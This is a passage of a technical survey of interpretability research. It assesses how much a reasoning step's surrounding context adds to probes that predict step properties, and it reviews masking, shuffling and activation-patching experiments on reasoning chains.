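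The cleanest test would set the ceiling on context-free accuracy at 50 per cent. From a large set of chains, an analyst could collect sentences that occur word for word as important steps in some chains and removable steps in others, and keep equal numbers of important and removable copies of each sentence. Every context-free classifier would then score exactly 50 per cent, however good its encoding. Suppose a full-context probe scored above 50 per cent on problems absent from its training set. If the comparison used only pairs from the same chain or chains balanced in advance, the advantage would have to come from how each step relates to its context. But the qualifying sentences would mostly be short and generic, and the size of the gap might be different for a long calculation.

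## How much context adds for other properties of a step

Researchers have also trained classifiers to identify the operation a step performs, its number in the chain, whether the chain will end in a correct answer, whether a response will be harmful, and which step made an AI agent fail. These studies rarely run the same steps through the same model with and without context, as Nikankin and colleagues did. Most keep the context and compare a classifier that uses activations with one that uses text, so they provide only indirect evidence of how much context adds.

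### The operation a step performs

Jeong and colleagues based their eight labels on *How to Solve It*, a 1945 book by the mathematician George Pólya that divides problem-solving into understanding the problem, planning, carrying out the plan and looking back.

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extraction | "The notebooks and the pen cost 20 dollars together." |
| Direct mapping (words to symbols) | "So 3x + 5 = 20." |
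| Decomposition | "First find the price of one notebook, then double it." |
| Recall | "The area of a circle is πr²." |
| Deduction | "x is a whole number above 3, so x ≥ 4." |
| Algebraic manipulation | "3x + 5 = 20, so 3x = 15." |
| Arithmetic computation | "2 × 5 = 10." |
| Final answer | "Therefore, two notebooks cost 10 dollars." |

Most of these step types can be recognised from the step's text alone. For example, "2 × 5 = 10" is arithmetic in any chain. But some cases depend on context. Stating the circle formula is recall if the model retrieved it from memory, and extraction if the problem supplied it.

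The labels could reflect such differences, because GPT-5 assigned them while dividing up whole chains, and the people who checked a sample received up to 400 tokens of surrounding text. The labels are also noisy, since all three annotators chose the same one for only 50 of the 84 sampled stretches. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.715 between GPT-5 and the human majority.

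For the probe, Jeong and colleagues compress each vector to 128 numbers and apply linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the labelled groups. Eight groups give at most seven such directions. In this seven-dimensional space, each operation c gets a direction d, and each test stretch i gets a score for that operation:

d_c = (μ_c − μ_other) / ‖μ_c − μ_other‖

score(i, c) = z_i · d_c

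Here μ_c is the average vector of the training stretches with operation c, μ_other is the average vector of all the other training stretches, and z_i is the vector of the test stretch. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the eight operations, with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) after the slash. Guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5 and an AUPRC of about 0.125.

| What the classifier receives | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma4-31B |
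|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.718 / 0.279 | 0.708 / 0.269 | 0.751 / 0.311 |
| Words only | 0.849 / 0.549 | 0.854 / 0.562 | 0.802 / 0.466 |
| Activations | 0.937 / 0.742 | 0.895 / 0.646 | 0.899 / 0.641 |

This comparison does not include activations computed without the context. The words-only classifier is a logistic regression on word counts or TF-IDF features from the stretch, so it differs from the probe in both its encoder and its access to context. A stronger encoder that read only the stretch might close some or all of the 0.088 gap for Qwen3-8B. For decomposition, which tends to use stock phrases, the words-only classifier's AUPRC was slightly higher than the probe's.

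The Qwen3-8B probe does more than spot keywords, since it still reached an AUROC of 0.919 on stretches containing words typical of a different operation. It probably doesn't depend much on recognising the problem, because only 14 of the 608 questions appeared in both the training and the test data, and the same probes scored 0.938 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These results don't show that the probe uses context, though, because a stretch can have meaning beyond its keywords that doesn't depend on anything outside the stretch.

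Jeong and colleagues also found that the same common word has different middle-layer vectors in different operations, but this finding has a similar limitation. For each pair of operations, they compared the words that were among the ten most frequent in both. For deduction and decomposition, these were "a", "is", "of", "so", "that", "the" and "to". The difference must come from preceding text, but some of that text is in the same stretch. In "x is a whole number above 3, so x ≥ 4", the premises come just before "so", and they would still be there if the model were given only that stretch. The result shows that a word's vector depends on the text before it, but not that this text has to include earlier steps. A better test would use only words that open a stretch, as Jeong and colleagues do when they mask attention.

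### A step's number

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to begin every reasoning step with the word "Step". For each step number, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish that step from all the others, using the activations of the token just before each "Step". On GSM8K, accuracy for step 1 was above 0.99 at every layer of every version, and step 2 reached that level by layer 2. Later steps reached high accuracy only at deeper layers. For step 5, accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.77 at layer 0 and passed 0.90 only after layer 6.

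The context was present throughout. The result for step 1 is probably weak evidence about reasoning. The token before "Step 1" comes before any reasoning and is likely to be the end of the prompt template, which is the same for every problem, so it is easy to tell apart from tokens that end a sentence of mathematics. The later results have a different weakness, because the model can pick up the number from the step's own opening words. The token before "Step 4", for example, ends a passage that begins with "Step 3". Those opening words would still be there if the step ran alone, so the accuracy gap could be close to zero.

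A second experiment avoids most of this problem. When Sun and colleagues removed the formatting instructions, the instruction-tuned version still wrote "Step" labels in 64.5 per cent of its answers. In the remaining answers, they took activations at natural boundaries such as paragraph breaks and applied the classifiers trained on the formatted chains. At the best layer, accuracy was above 0.84 for every step number, compared with an average of 0.59 for classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Some of these answers were numbered lists, but most had no written numbers, so the information had to come from the context.

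Sun and colleagues conclude that the model tracks its progress through the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that activations reflect how much text has come before. Step 5 nearly always comes later than step 2, and the same would be true in a chain of meaningless sentences. Shuffling the labels doesn't separate the two explanations, because it breaks the labels' link with both position and progress. Comparing steps at similar positions would be more informative, for example step 2 of a chain with long steps and step 5 of a chain with short ones, when both end about 150 tokens in.

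Position may also contribute to the accuracy gap for other properties. An isolated step loses its position in the chain, and position alone gave an AUROC of about 0.7 for operations. For step importance, the contribution is probably small, since Nikankin and colleagues found only a low correlation between a step's relative position and their probe's predictions.

### Whether the answer will be right

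Whether a chain ends up correct is a property of the whole chain, but researchers often try to predict it partway through. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) did this for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, AQuA (algebra), Olympiad (competition problems) and Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises). For each model and set, they trained on 10,000 chains and tested on 1,000, half of them correct. The probe uses the model's activations at the last token so far. The text-only baseline uses vectors that BERT, an older language model, produces from the same question and partial chain. The table shows accuracy in per cent before the model writes anything, halfway through, and at the end.

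| Model | Problems | Probe: 0% / 50% / 100% of chain | BERT: 0% / 50% / 100% of chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | AQuA | 60.0 / 60.1 / 69.4 | 53.5 / 53.5 / 50.6 |
| Llama | Olympiad | 76.4 / 76.5 / 75.9 | 69.1 / 67.4 / 66.9 |
| Llama | Cn-k12 | 69.1 / 67.2 / 70.9 | 66.2 / 64.3 / 62.4 |
| Mistral | AQuA | 64.7 / 65.1 / 80.2 | 60.1 / 63.7 / 71.8 |
| Mistral | Olympiad | 71.8 / 74.2 / 75.9 | 68.8 / 68.6 / 69.6 |
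| Mistral | Cn-k12 | 67.1 / 67.8 / 71.4 | 65.5 / 64.8 / 68.5 |

With 1,000 test chains, differences of up to about 3 points could be due to chance. Success is clearly predictable before the model generates any reasoning, and for Llama on Olympiad and Cn-k12, the finished chain doesn't reliably improve the prediction. Afzal and colleagues infer that the activations contain information about intermediate calculations that BERT can't extract. Before generation, however, the probe's lead over BERT is only 1.6 to 7.3 points. They seem not to have fine-tuned BERT for the task. They also appear to have chosen the probe's layer by its accuracy on the test set, which favours the probe. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so some inputs would not have fitted.

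The scores over time are also hard to compare, because the "before" score comes from the last token of the prompt, which is probably the same template token in every problem, whereas a cut partway through a chain can land anywhere in a sentence. This may be why the probe's accuracy on AQuA falls to 51.5 per cent for Llama and 54.4 per cent for Mistral after a tenth of the chain, then recovers by the next cut. The layer also seems to have been chosen using the "before" scores, which would make later steps look less useful than they are.

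Cutting by percentage can also reveal the chain's length. The first tenth of a 300-token chain ends at token 30, and the first tenth of a 500-token chain ends at token 50. If activations reflect position, a probe can predict the chain's full length from them. Afzal and colleagues stopped every chain at 512 tokens, so many of the longest ones probably have no final answer.

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) run a probe at every token and train a second classifier on how the probe's output changes over time. Their results depend heavily on whether progress through the reasoning is measured as a percentage or in tokens. Predictions of mathematical errors were nearly at their best after 5 per cent of the reasoning, but on the token scale they were still improving at 4,000 tokens, because the mathematics chains varied sixfold in length.

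In Sun and colleagues' results on GSM8K, features from around the final answer marker predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for features from the first two or three steps. By the final answer marker, the model has finished its calculation. The type of problem may also matter. Competition problems vary widely in difficulty, so the chance of success can be predicted fairly well from the question alone, while grade-school problems are more alike.

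None of these comparisons removes the context, but they suggest that in some settings the prompt is the part of the context that matters most. The problem is a much better guide to whether an Olympiad solution will succeed than a step such as "So x = 5." If an analyst labelled every step by whether its chain turned out to be correct, a probe could succeed just by recognising the chain, so the analyst would have to test it on problems left out of training entirely.

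### A response with and without its prompt

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also predict whether a reasoning model's final response will be harmful, and they train some of their probes on responses without the user's prompt. This could mean that the model processed the response without the prompt, or that it processed both and the probe read only the response's tokens. Only the first removes the prompt as context, because in the second, attention may already have carried information from the prompt into the response.

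One template for the training data presents a prompt and a response as a conversation. The other contains only the response, after a line announcing potentially harmful content, so the model runs without the user's prompt. The unit is a whole response instead of a step. At test time, both kinds of probe read activations that the model computed over the real prompt and its reasoning.

| Model | AUROC, trained with prompts (%) | AUROC, trained on responses only (%) |
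|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.9 | 94.7 |

The drop of 1 to 11 points combines the effect of leaving prompts out of the training data with the effect of a mismatch between training and test data. It is not an accuracy gap, because the test vectors have full context in both columns. Still, training without prompts works surprisingly well, so much of what makes a response harmful must be recognisable in the response itself. The probe may also react to harmful content in the test prompt.

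Chrabąszcz and colleagues also give results for each layer of one 32-layer model under the labels "P+R" and "Response only", which they don't define. The best AUROC was 0.952 for "P+R" and 0.945 for "Response only". This small difference would be good evidence that the prompt adds very little if the model was run again without the prompt, but it would not show how much the prompt contributes if the probe just skipped the prompt's tokens.

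Qwen3-8B, given the reasoning but not the user's prompt, scored between 71 and 84 per cent. This is a weak text comparison because the model had to answer with one word, so it could not rank cases by how likely they were to be harmful, which puts it at a disadvantage on AUROC.

Because of rounding errors, an earlier version of the work reported that probes performed near chance when activations were averaged over tokens. The classifier subtracted two scores in the thousands that differed by about 1, in a number format whose neighbouring values at that size are 8 to 16 apart. With more precise arithmetic, probes on averaged activations reached an average AUROC of 91.9 per cent. This matters for research on steps, where most vectors are averages.

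### The step that made an agent fail

When an AI agent fails at a task, a developer may want to know which step went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tests whether the benchmarks for this problem require comparing steps. One benchmark, Who&When Pro, includes 3,276 logs from agents built with the software library smolagents, averaging about 4.6 steps each. The paper's classifier, a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, scores each step separately and picks the one with the highest score. Its training data never includes other logs of the same task.

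| What the classifier receives from each step | All logs (%) | Logs whose error is not in the last step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Reasoning and code field | 93.9 | 88.1 |
| Reasoning and observation | 92.5 | 84.9 |
| Everything | 91.9 | 84.0 |
| Everything except reasoning | 72.1 | 48.5 |

Each score is context-free because the classifier uses nothing from other steps to compute it. The code and the observation (what the agent's action returned) are parts of the same step, so the drop when they are added doesn't show that context is harmful. A perfect learner could ignore them, but this classifier is limited to 20,000 words and word pairs, so irrelevant text can displace useful features and add noise.

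The classifier's 95.2 per cent may reflect how the benchmark creates its errors. Its makers add an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, which produces the error, and then let the run continue. The faulty step is therefore the only one written under a special instruction, and the classifier may be detecting traces of that instruction in the wording. So the result does not necessarily mean that an agent's error can almost always be found without knowing what came before.

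Two logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks, illustrate the difference. In one, the agent decides that a CD can stand in for a cellphone, which a careful reader could reject from that step alone. In the other, it states that a book "has been accounted for", which is false only because the agent hadn't found the book. The classifier picks the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent logs, including these two, but it cannot have checked the claim about the book. Its largest weights are on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". The audit's tests do not establish how many errors are obvious from the step itself and how many are detectable from the wording of the injection.

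Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both injected errors and failures that agents produced on their own. A word classifier that reads one turn at a time found 65.7 per cent of the injected errors but 20.0 per cent of the natural ones. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations had a similar gap even though it had access to every turn so far, finding 77.8 per cent of the injected errors and 30.9 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which also read all the turns but was not trained on the benchmark, found 48.1 per cent of the injected errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones.

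Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because every coding failure in the test set is injected and most of the natural failures come from agentic tasks. Among the 68 agentic failures, the differences shrink to 12.5 points for the word classifier and 8.5 for the probe, too small to be reliable with so few cases. A larger sample of 468 agentic failures provides better evidence: the words of a turn were more useful than its position, length and formatting for injected errors (64.2 against 44.6 per cent), but not for natural ones (58.1 against 63.1). The smolagents result therefore probably depends largely on how the benchmark's makers produced the labels, and a similar score on natural failures would be surprising.

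### What makes a property depend on context

Someone reading only a single step can nearly always tell whether it involves arithmetic. They can't tell the step's number unless it is written down, and they need the earlier steps to tell whether it repeats or contradicts a previous result.

Relations between steps leave traces in the wording, so a property's definition does not determine how much context improves accuracy. A sentence that begins with "Alternatively" probably departs from the earlier steps, and a classifier can learn this without reading them. Injected errors are an extreme case. Detecting them should require comparison, but they can be predicted from one step's vocabulary. Conversely, a property of a single step can depend on context. "Then compute their average." is clearly a computation, but its correctness depends on what "their" refers to.

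Properties also differ in the kind of context they need.

| Property | What the step's own text can supply | What context can add |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Nearly everything | The source of a formula or claim |
| Step number | A written number, if there is one | The amount of text so far |
| Eventual correctness | Visible mistakes or doubts | The problem's difficulty, earlier mistakes |
| Harmfulness of a response | Much of the content | The request it answers |
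| Location of a natural error | Claims that are wrong on their face | The facts that a claim contradicts |
| Step importance | Whether it states a result | Whether other steps make it unnecessary |

Two properties could have the same accuracy gap for different reasons. A 15-point gap for step number might mean only that the model keeps track of length. The same gap for natural errors, on problems the probe had not seen, would be much more interesting, because detecting these errors would require information about how a claim fits with earlier facts.

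Context adds more for step importance than for some properties and less than for others. Nikankin and colleagues define their importance labels in terms of the rest of the chain, but isolated steps still predict the labels fairly well for some models, presumably because important steps often look like results.

The operation labels could help interpret that study's gap. An analyst could label the same steps by operation and train probes to predict those labels from the existing full-context and context-free vectors. The accuracy gap for operations should be small, since a step's text usually reveals its operation. If it were near 20 points for the two smaller DeepSeek models, the likely cause would be how those models encode isolated text, which would probably also explain much of their gap for step importance.

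## Tests of whether the model uses the earlier tokens

An accuracy gap shows that a probe predicts a label better when the model has read the context, but the model may not use the extra information. To test whether it does, researchers hide earlier tokens from later ones or overwrite a step's activations as the model runs, then measure what changes. Hiding the text just before a step changes that step's activations, but changing a single step's activations rarely changes the final answer.

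### Information present and information used

An analyst trains a probe separately from the model, so the probe can pick up a pattern that no later layer responds to. Suppose one entry of a step's vector, u, records the value of x, and another, v, records the subject of the problem. Suppose also that the later layers compute:

output = 3u + 0v

A probe could read v perfectly even if setting v to zero would leave the model's output unchanged. In an extreme case, Nikankin and colleagues' probes beat chance on the activations of a model with random weights, which can't solve the problems and so can't be using the information to solve them.

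To show that the model uses information from the earlier tokens, the analyst has to change that information, hold everything else fixed and check whether the output changes. If it does, the output depends on whatever the analyst changed. If the output stays the same, the model may still use the information but have a second copy of it.

Testing whether earlier tokens shape a step's activations requires a different intervention from testing whether the model relies on this influence when it writes later steps or the answer. The influence can exist without the model relying on it, because causal attention lets every later token attend to the context directly. In the notebook chain, the activations at step 3, "So x = 5.", may record that 5 is the price of a notebook. But step 4 can also attend directly to step 1, which defines x as that price, so removing the record from step 3 might make no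 difference.

### Hiding the 30 tokens before a step

Jeong and colleagues used a masking experiment to test whether earlier tokens affect a step's activations. When they blocked the first token of a stretch from attending to the 30 tokens before it, that token's score for the labelled operation fell by 0.44 on average. The drop was statistically significant for five of the eight operations (arithmetic, extraction, direct mapping, recall and final answers), but not for decomposition, deduction or algebraic manipulation. The score has no natural unit, so it is hard to say whether 0.44 is a large drop.

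The text was the same in both runs, so the blocked attention must have caused the change. But the block applies only to the first token, and every other token in the stretch can still attend to the 30 tokens. The first token also depends unusually heavily on context. A stretch that begins with "So" might be a deduction, a calculation or the final answer, and only the preceding text could indicate which. By the middle of the stretch, its own words may have made this clear. The effect on a vector averaged over the whole step could therefore be much smaller.

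Thirty tokens is also only about the length of one sentence in the chains that Bogdan and colleagues collected, so the main result is about local context.

As a control, Jeong and colleagues masked a randomly chosen block from further back, matched in length to the stretch just before the target. This generally lowered the score less than masking the preceding stretch, which lowered it less than masking the last 30 tokens. Recall was the exception, with a relatively large drop when the random block was masked. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the problem statement or an earlier subgoal can prompt the model to recall a formula. That is plausible, but the control used far fewer stretches, which were not a representative sample, and they treat it as a supplementary check. They also warn against comparing the sizes of the other two effects, because the masks differ in length and apply to different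 examples. The control therefore suggests that recent text matters more than older text, but it doesn't show how much more.

They ran the same test on a novel, *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, with labels such as question, response and speculation. Masking 30 tokens produced no overall drop (a change of +0.04), which they take as a sign that the effect is specific to reasoning. This comparison is weak because the probe barely detected the novel's labels in the first place, so masking had little signal to remove. The probe's average AUROC across layers was 0.551 for the novel, compared with 0.936 for reasoning operations.

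### Hiding a sentence from everything after it

To measure how much each sentence in a chain affects later sentences, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to that sentence, in every layer, and ran the model over the same text. They did this for their 20 chains, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems. At each later token, they compared the model's predictions with and without the block using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They then averaged the logarithm of this divergence over the tokens of each later sentence to get the blocked sentence's effect on it.

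This method is called attention suppression. It works only if the model behaves more or less normally with a sentence missing from its view, which is doubtful. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when a mask hides tokens that had a total weight of m, the weight a on any other token becomes:

new weight = a / (1 − m)

If the hidden sentence had 30 per cent of the attention weight, hiding it increases every other weight by 43 per cent. This changes the update to the later token even if the hidden sentence contributed nothing useful. The model was also probably never trained on text with a sentence hidden in this way, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that suppression forces it to process unfamiliar input.

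They therefore checked the results against resampling, which has the model rewrite the chain many times from a given point and doesn't interfere with attention. The two measures of how strongly one sentence affects another were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 chains. The mean rank correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects, which pass through the sentences in between. Suppression should mainly capture direct effects, which probably dominate between neighbouring sentences.

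A correlation of 0.20, when squared, means that one ranking accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in the other. For nearby sentences, the figure is about 12 per cent. Some of this agreement could be due to distance alone, if both measures shrink as sentences get further apart. The agreement suggests that suppression detects real dependencies on average, but it is too weak to support much confidence in any single link.

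Some individual links are nevertheless plausible. In one chain, the model works out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first gives 20, and sentence 12 is a plan to check that answer. Converting through decimal then gives 19. The model points out the conflict and explains at sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. Hiding sentence 12 had locally strong effects on sentences 43 and 66, which are 31 and 54 sentences later. This is evidence that distant text can affect the model's predictions, although it comes from one chain that the researchers chose as an illustration.

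Suppression can't show which property of the hidden sentence mattered. Hiding "So x = 5." from step 4 removes both the digit 5 in its text and anything the context added to that sentence's activations. If the model then fails to predict "2 × 5", the missing digit is enough to explain the failure.

### Receiver heads

Attention in each layer consists of several units called heads, each with its own weights. Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention that every sentence receives from later ones, counting only pairs at least four sentences apart. They then computed the kurtosis of these averages:

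kurtosis = average of (a − mean)⁴ / (average of (a − mean)²)²

Here a is the attention that one sentence receives. Kurtosis is high when a few values are far from the rest. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a head gave one sentence out of 20 a high weight and the other 19 the same low weight, the kurtosis would be about 18.

Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with high kurtosis receiver heads. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so it is fairly stable across problems. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also attended most to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads averaged 0.45, so most of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and very little to calculations.

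Receiver heads show that the model can attend to particular sentences well before the current one, but attention weights alone don't show that the output depends on those sentences. Disabling receiver heads lowered accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads, which is better evidence that receiver heads do something useful. However, disabling a head removes everything it does, including its attention to nearby text. Sentences that received more attention also tended to have more influence as measured by resampling, but the correlation was only 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues note that a sentence's position in the chain also affects these attention scores.

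### Replacing one step at a time

Nikankin and colleagues came closer to testing whether the model relies on what the context adds to a step. They altered one step of a chain, left the others as they were, and measured sufficiency, again over five attempts. They either deleted the step, replaced it with repetitions of "Let me think..." padded to the same length, replaced it with a paraphrase written by Gemini-2.5-Flash, or kept its text but replaced its activations with the average from ten unrelated chains.

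| Intervention | The step's content | What the context added to the step |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Lost | Lost |
| Filler | Lost | Possibly kept in part, since the filler tokens also attend to the context |
| Paraphrase | Kept in other words | Mostly kept, because the model processes the paraphrase in place |
| Average over ten chains | Kept as far as the words alone supply it | Mostly lost |

The averaged activations are the most relevant to the accuracy gap. They remove from the step roughly what r_full has and r_free lacks, but later tokens can still attend to the real context.

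In the vast majority of cases, no intervention had a meaningful effect on sufficiency. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the chains, and give it as a reason for labelling importance by deleting many steps together.

Redundancy is probably a large part of the explanation, but the design would also hide some kinds of use because the later steps keep their original text. Suppose the model did rely on what the context added to "So x = 5." when it first wrote "Two notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10 dollars." By the time of the intervention, the 10 is already in the text, and overwriting the activations at step 3 can't remove it. Also, with five attempts, sufficiency can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, so a small loss of reliability would usually go unnoticed.

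Nikankin and colleagues therefore also measured how far the activations of later steps moved. Removing a step or replacing it with filler generally moved them more than paraphrasing it or using averaged activations. This suggests that later processing depends more on the step's content than on its exact wording or on what the context added to it. Nikankin and colleagues don't report how large the differences were, and the differences weren't associated with any particular type of step.

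### What the null results mean for a large accuracy gap

DeepSeek-7B has a gap of 25 points on HARP. One might infer that the model relies heavily on context-dependent activations at each step, but the replacement experiment gives no support for this. The answer usually survived when a step lost most of what its own context had contributed. Three explanations fit both results:

- The model computes something that correlates with importance but doesn't use it.
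- The model uses it, but other steps or the context itself can supply the same information.
- The model uses it to decide what to write next, which an experiment with fixed later text can't detect.

The size of the gap doesn't help to choose among them, because the same gap could arise under all three.

A more sensitive test would use the pruned chains that the labelling procedure already produces. These chains have little redundancy by design, and deleting an important step often makes the model fail. An analyst could take the steps whose deletion lowers sufficiency, keep them in the chain, and replace their activations with averages from unrelated chains. If the model still answered correctly, the step's words would be enough. If it failed about as often as after deletion, it would probably have relied on what the context added. Some failures might occur because the averages are artificial,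 so the analyst should also try activations from a single unrelated chain.

To test the third explanation, the analyst would let the model continue from the altered step. If the next step stayed the same, the context-dependent part of the activations would matter little even while the model is writing.

### Shuffling a finished chain

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, changed the text of the chain instead of its activations. One language model writes a reasoning chain, and a model then answers the question given that fixed chain. "Probe time" refers to this answering stage and doesn't involve trained classifiers. They used eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and in some pairings the same model wrote the chain and gave the answer.

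They shuffled the chain in several ways. Sentence shuffling randomises the order of the sentences but keeps each one intact. Word shuffling randomises the order of all the words. For intermediate degrees of shuffling, they cut the chain into windows of n consecutive words and shuffled the windows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the eight pairings, on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and MATH-Hard (competition mathematics).

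| What the model receives | MMLU-Pro, pairing D | MATH-Hard, pairing D | MATH-Hard, pairing H |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 49.9 | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 | 36.8 | 28.3 |
| Three-word windows shuffled | 78.3 | 57.3 | 43.7 |
| Five-word windows shuffled | 81.3 | 65.7 | 58.0 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 70.8 | 79.7 |
| Original chain | 84.2 | 72.3 | 76.7 |

The order of the sentences hardly matters here. The small differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. Wang and Wei measure what short windows add with a ratio:

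recovery(n) = (accuracy with n-word windows − accuracy with shuffled words) / (accuracy with shuffled sentences − accuracy with shuffled words)

For pairing D on MMLU-Pro, three-word windows recover (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6), or 63 per cent. Most pairings pass 50 per cent with windows of two or three words, but mathematics often needs longer ones. On MATH-Hard, four of the eight pairings needed five words, and pairing H recovered only 30 per cent with three. Wang and Wei suggest that mathematical evidence may require short combinations of quantities and operators, which three-word windows often split.

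To test whether the model just copies the answer from the chain, Wang and Wei deleted every sentence that declares an answer, about 3 to 11 per cent of the words. Accuracy on three multiple-choice datasets stayed almost the same, with or without sentence shuffling. Accuracy declined gradually as they cut more from the end of the chain, so the useful material wasn't concentrated in a closing summary. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit. Shuffling the words of the question lowered accuracy much more than shuffling the chain, so the models aren't simply insensitive to word order.

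The answer-removal control is less convincing for mathematics, because a sentence like "2 × 5 = 10" can contain the answer without stating that it is the answer. Nikankin and colleagues used a stricter shortcut filter, and many of their chains failed it. Some of what remains after shuffling on MATH-Hard may therefore be the answer itself, contained in a short window.

The model can mostly do without the chain's original order, but these results don't show that distant text is unnecessary. Every word of the chain is still in the input, and the model can attend to all of it when it answers. The gradual loss from cutting off the end suggests that the model uses text from throughout the chain.

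After sentence shuffling, the model processes "So x = 5." with a different set of sentences before it. The question always comes before it, but any given sentence that used to precede it now does so only half the time. The step's activations must change, yet accuracy barely falls. The model doesn't seem to need each step encoded after the steps that led to it when it only has to read a finished chain and answer. This may be different when the model writes the chain, because it needs to know what step 3 established to produce step 4. Wang and Wei's experiments don't test this because they start with a finished chain.

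They also tested the role of very short context inside the model. In the middle of a run on fully shuffled words, they inserted activations from a run with three-word windows. Activations from the second and third positions of each window, where a word has one or two of its real neighbours before it, raised the score of the correct answer considerably more than those from the first. This is evidence that preceding neighbours shape the activations and that the answer depends on this effect. The evidence only covers a distance of up to two words.

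### Moving one vector into another run

Activation patching inserts activations from one run of a model into another. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used it in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* to test whether a single vector from a reasoning chain can help a model that has no chain. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each GSM8K problem twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for only the answer. At one layer, they replaced the activations of the last token in the answer-only prompt with those of one token in the chain, taken from the same layer. The model then continued writing as usual.

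| Model | Answer only (%) | With reasoning (%) | At least one patch works (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 84.6 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8 | 89.2 | 99.7 |

The last column is much less impressive than it looks, because each problem gets many attempts and only one has to succeed. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers, which would be about 2,400 attempts for a 150-token chain in a 32-layer model. In a control, they replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7 per cent of those patches still led to the right answer. With so many attempts, random vectors might well succeed at least once on most problems too.

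The average success rates are more informative. For Llama, patches from the first quarter of the chain worked 33.6 per cent of the time, and those from the last quarter 22.0 per cent. For Qwen, the rate fell from 36.0 to 23.2 per cent. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that information for solving the problem is concentrated in the early tokens.

There is a simpler explanation for much of this. A vector from a chain may carry the fact that the model is reasoning step by step, and so override the instruction to give only the answer. The question is still in the prompt, so the model could then solve the problem by itself. Several of the results fit this account:

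- When a patch led Llama to write out full reasoning, it got the right answer 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent when it just gave an answer.
- Early patches produced full reasoning more than twice as often as late ones (21.9 against 9.8 per cent).
- Patches from verbs worked far more often than patches from the numbers used in calculations (41.8 against 13.2 per cent for Llama).
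- With enough room to write, the best single location in the first quarter of the chain solved 80 per cent of the problems, close to the 84.6 per cent that Llama reaches when asked to reason.

This would also explain why patches sometimes succeed when the original chain was wrong, since the model attempts the problem again. Patching in vectors from chains about other problems would be a good test of this. If those worked nearly as often, the vectors would mainly be switching the model into reasoning and would contribute little information about the particular problem.

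Vectors from the last quarter of the chain did best when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, which left it little room to reason. Some late vectors therefore probably contain the answer or something close to it, which the model must have computed from the problem and the preceding reasoning. Finding these vectors required searching at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

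Patching shows that the model can use a vector in a place where it would never normally occur, but not that the model needs that vector in an ordinary run, where the whole chain is available. It is also weak evidence that distant reasoning matters, because the vectors that worked most often came from the beginning of the chain, where the model had read the problem but had done little reasoning.

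## Where isolated steps are useful and where they fail

Many studies of reasoning chains never use the activations of the model that wrote them. Researchers instead turn each step's text into a vector with a separate sentence encoder, or ask another language model whether two steps mean the same thing. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that such methods miss information about how important a step is. This criticism is partly right, but it applies to less of this work than it might seem. Leaving out the context is also an advantage for some questions.

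### What isolation makes easier

Context-free vectors take little storage. The sentence transformer that Bogdan and colleagues use produces 384 numbers per sentence, compared with 240,000 for the all-layer average in the earlier 48-layer example. For 100,000 steps, that is about 38 million numbers instead of 24 billion.

A text encoder also works without the weights of the model that wrote the chain. In *Global CoT Analysis*, Tyagi, Ivanova and colleagues used one on chains from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights Anthropic keeps private.

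Context-free vectors match steps by their text, wherever they occur. An analyst counting how often a model reaches "3x = 15" needs to match step 2 of one chain with step 40 of another if both contain that equation, but the two steps' full-context vectors would differ.

### Graphs of reasoning steps

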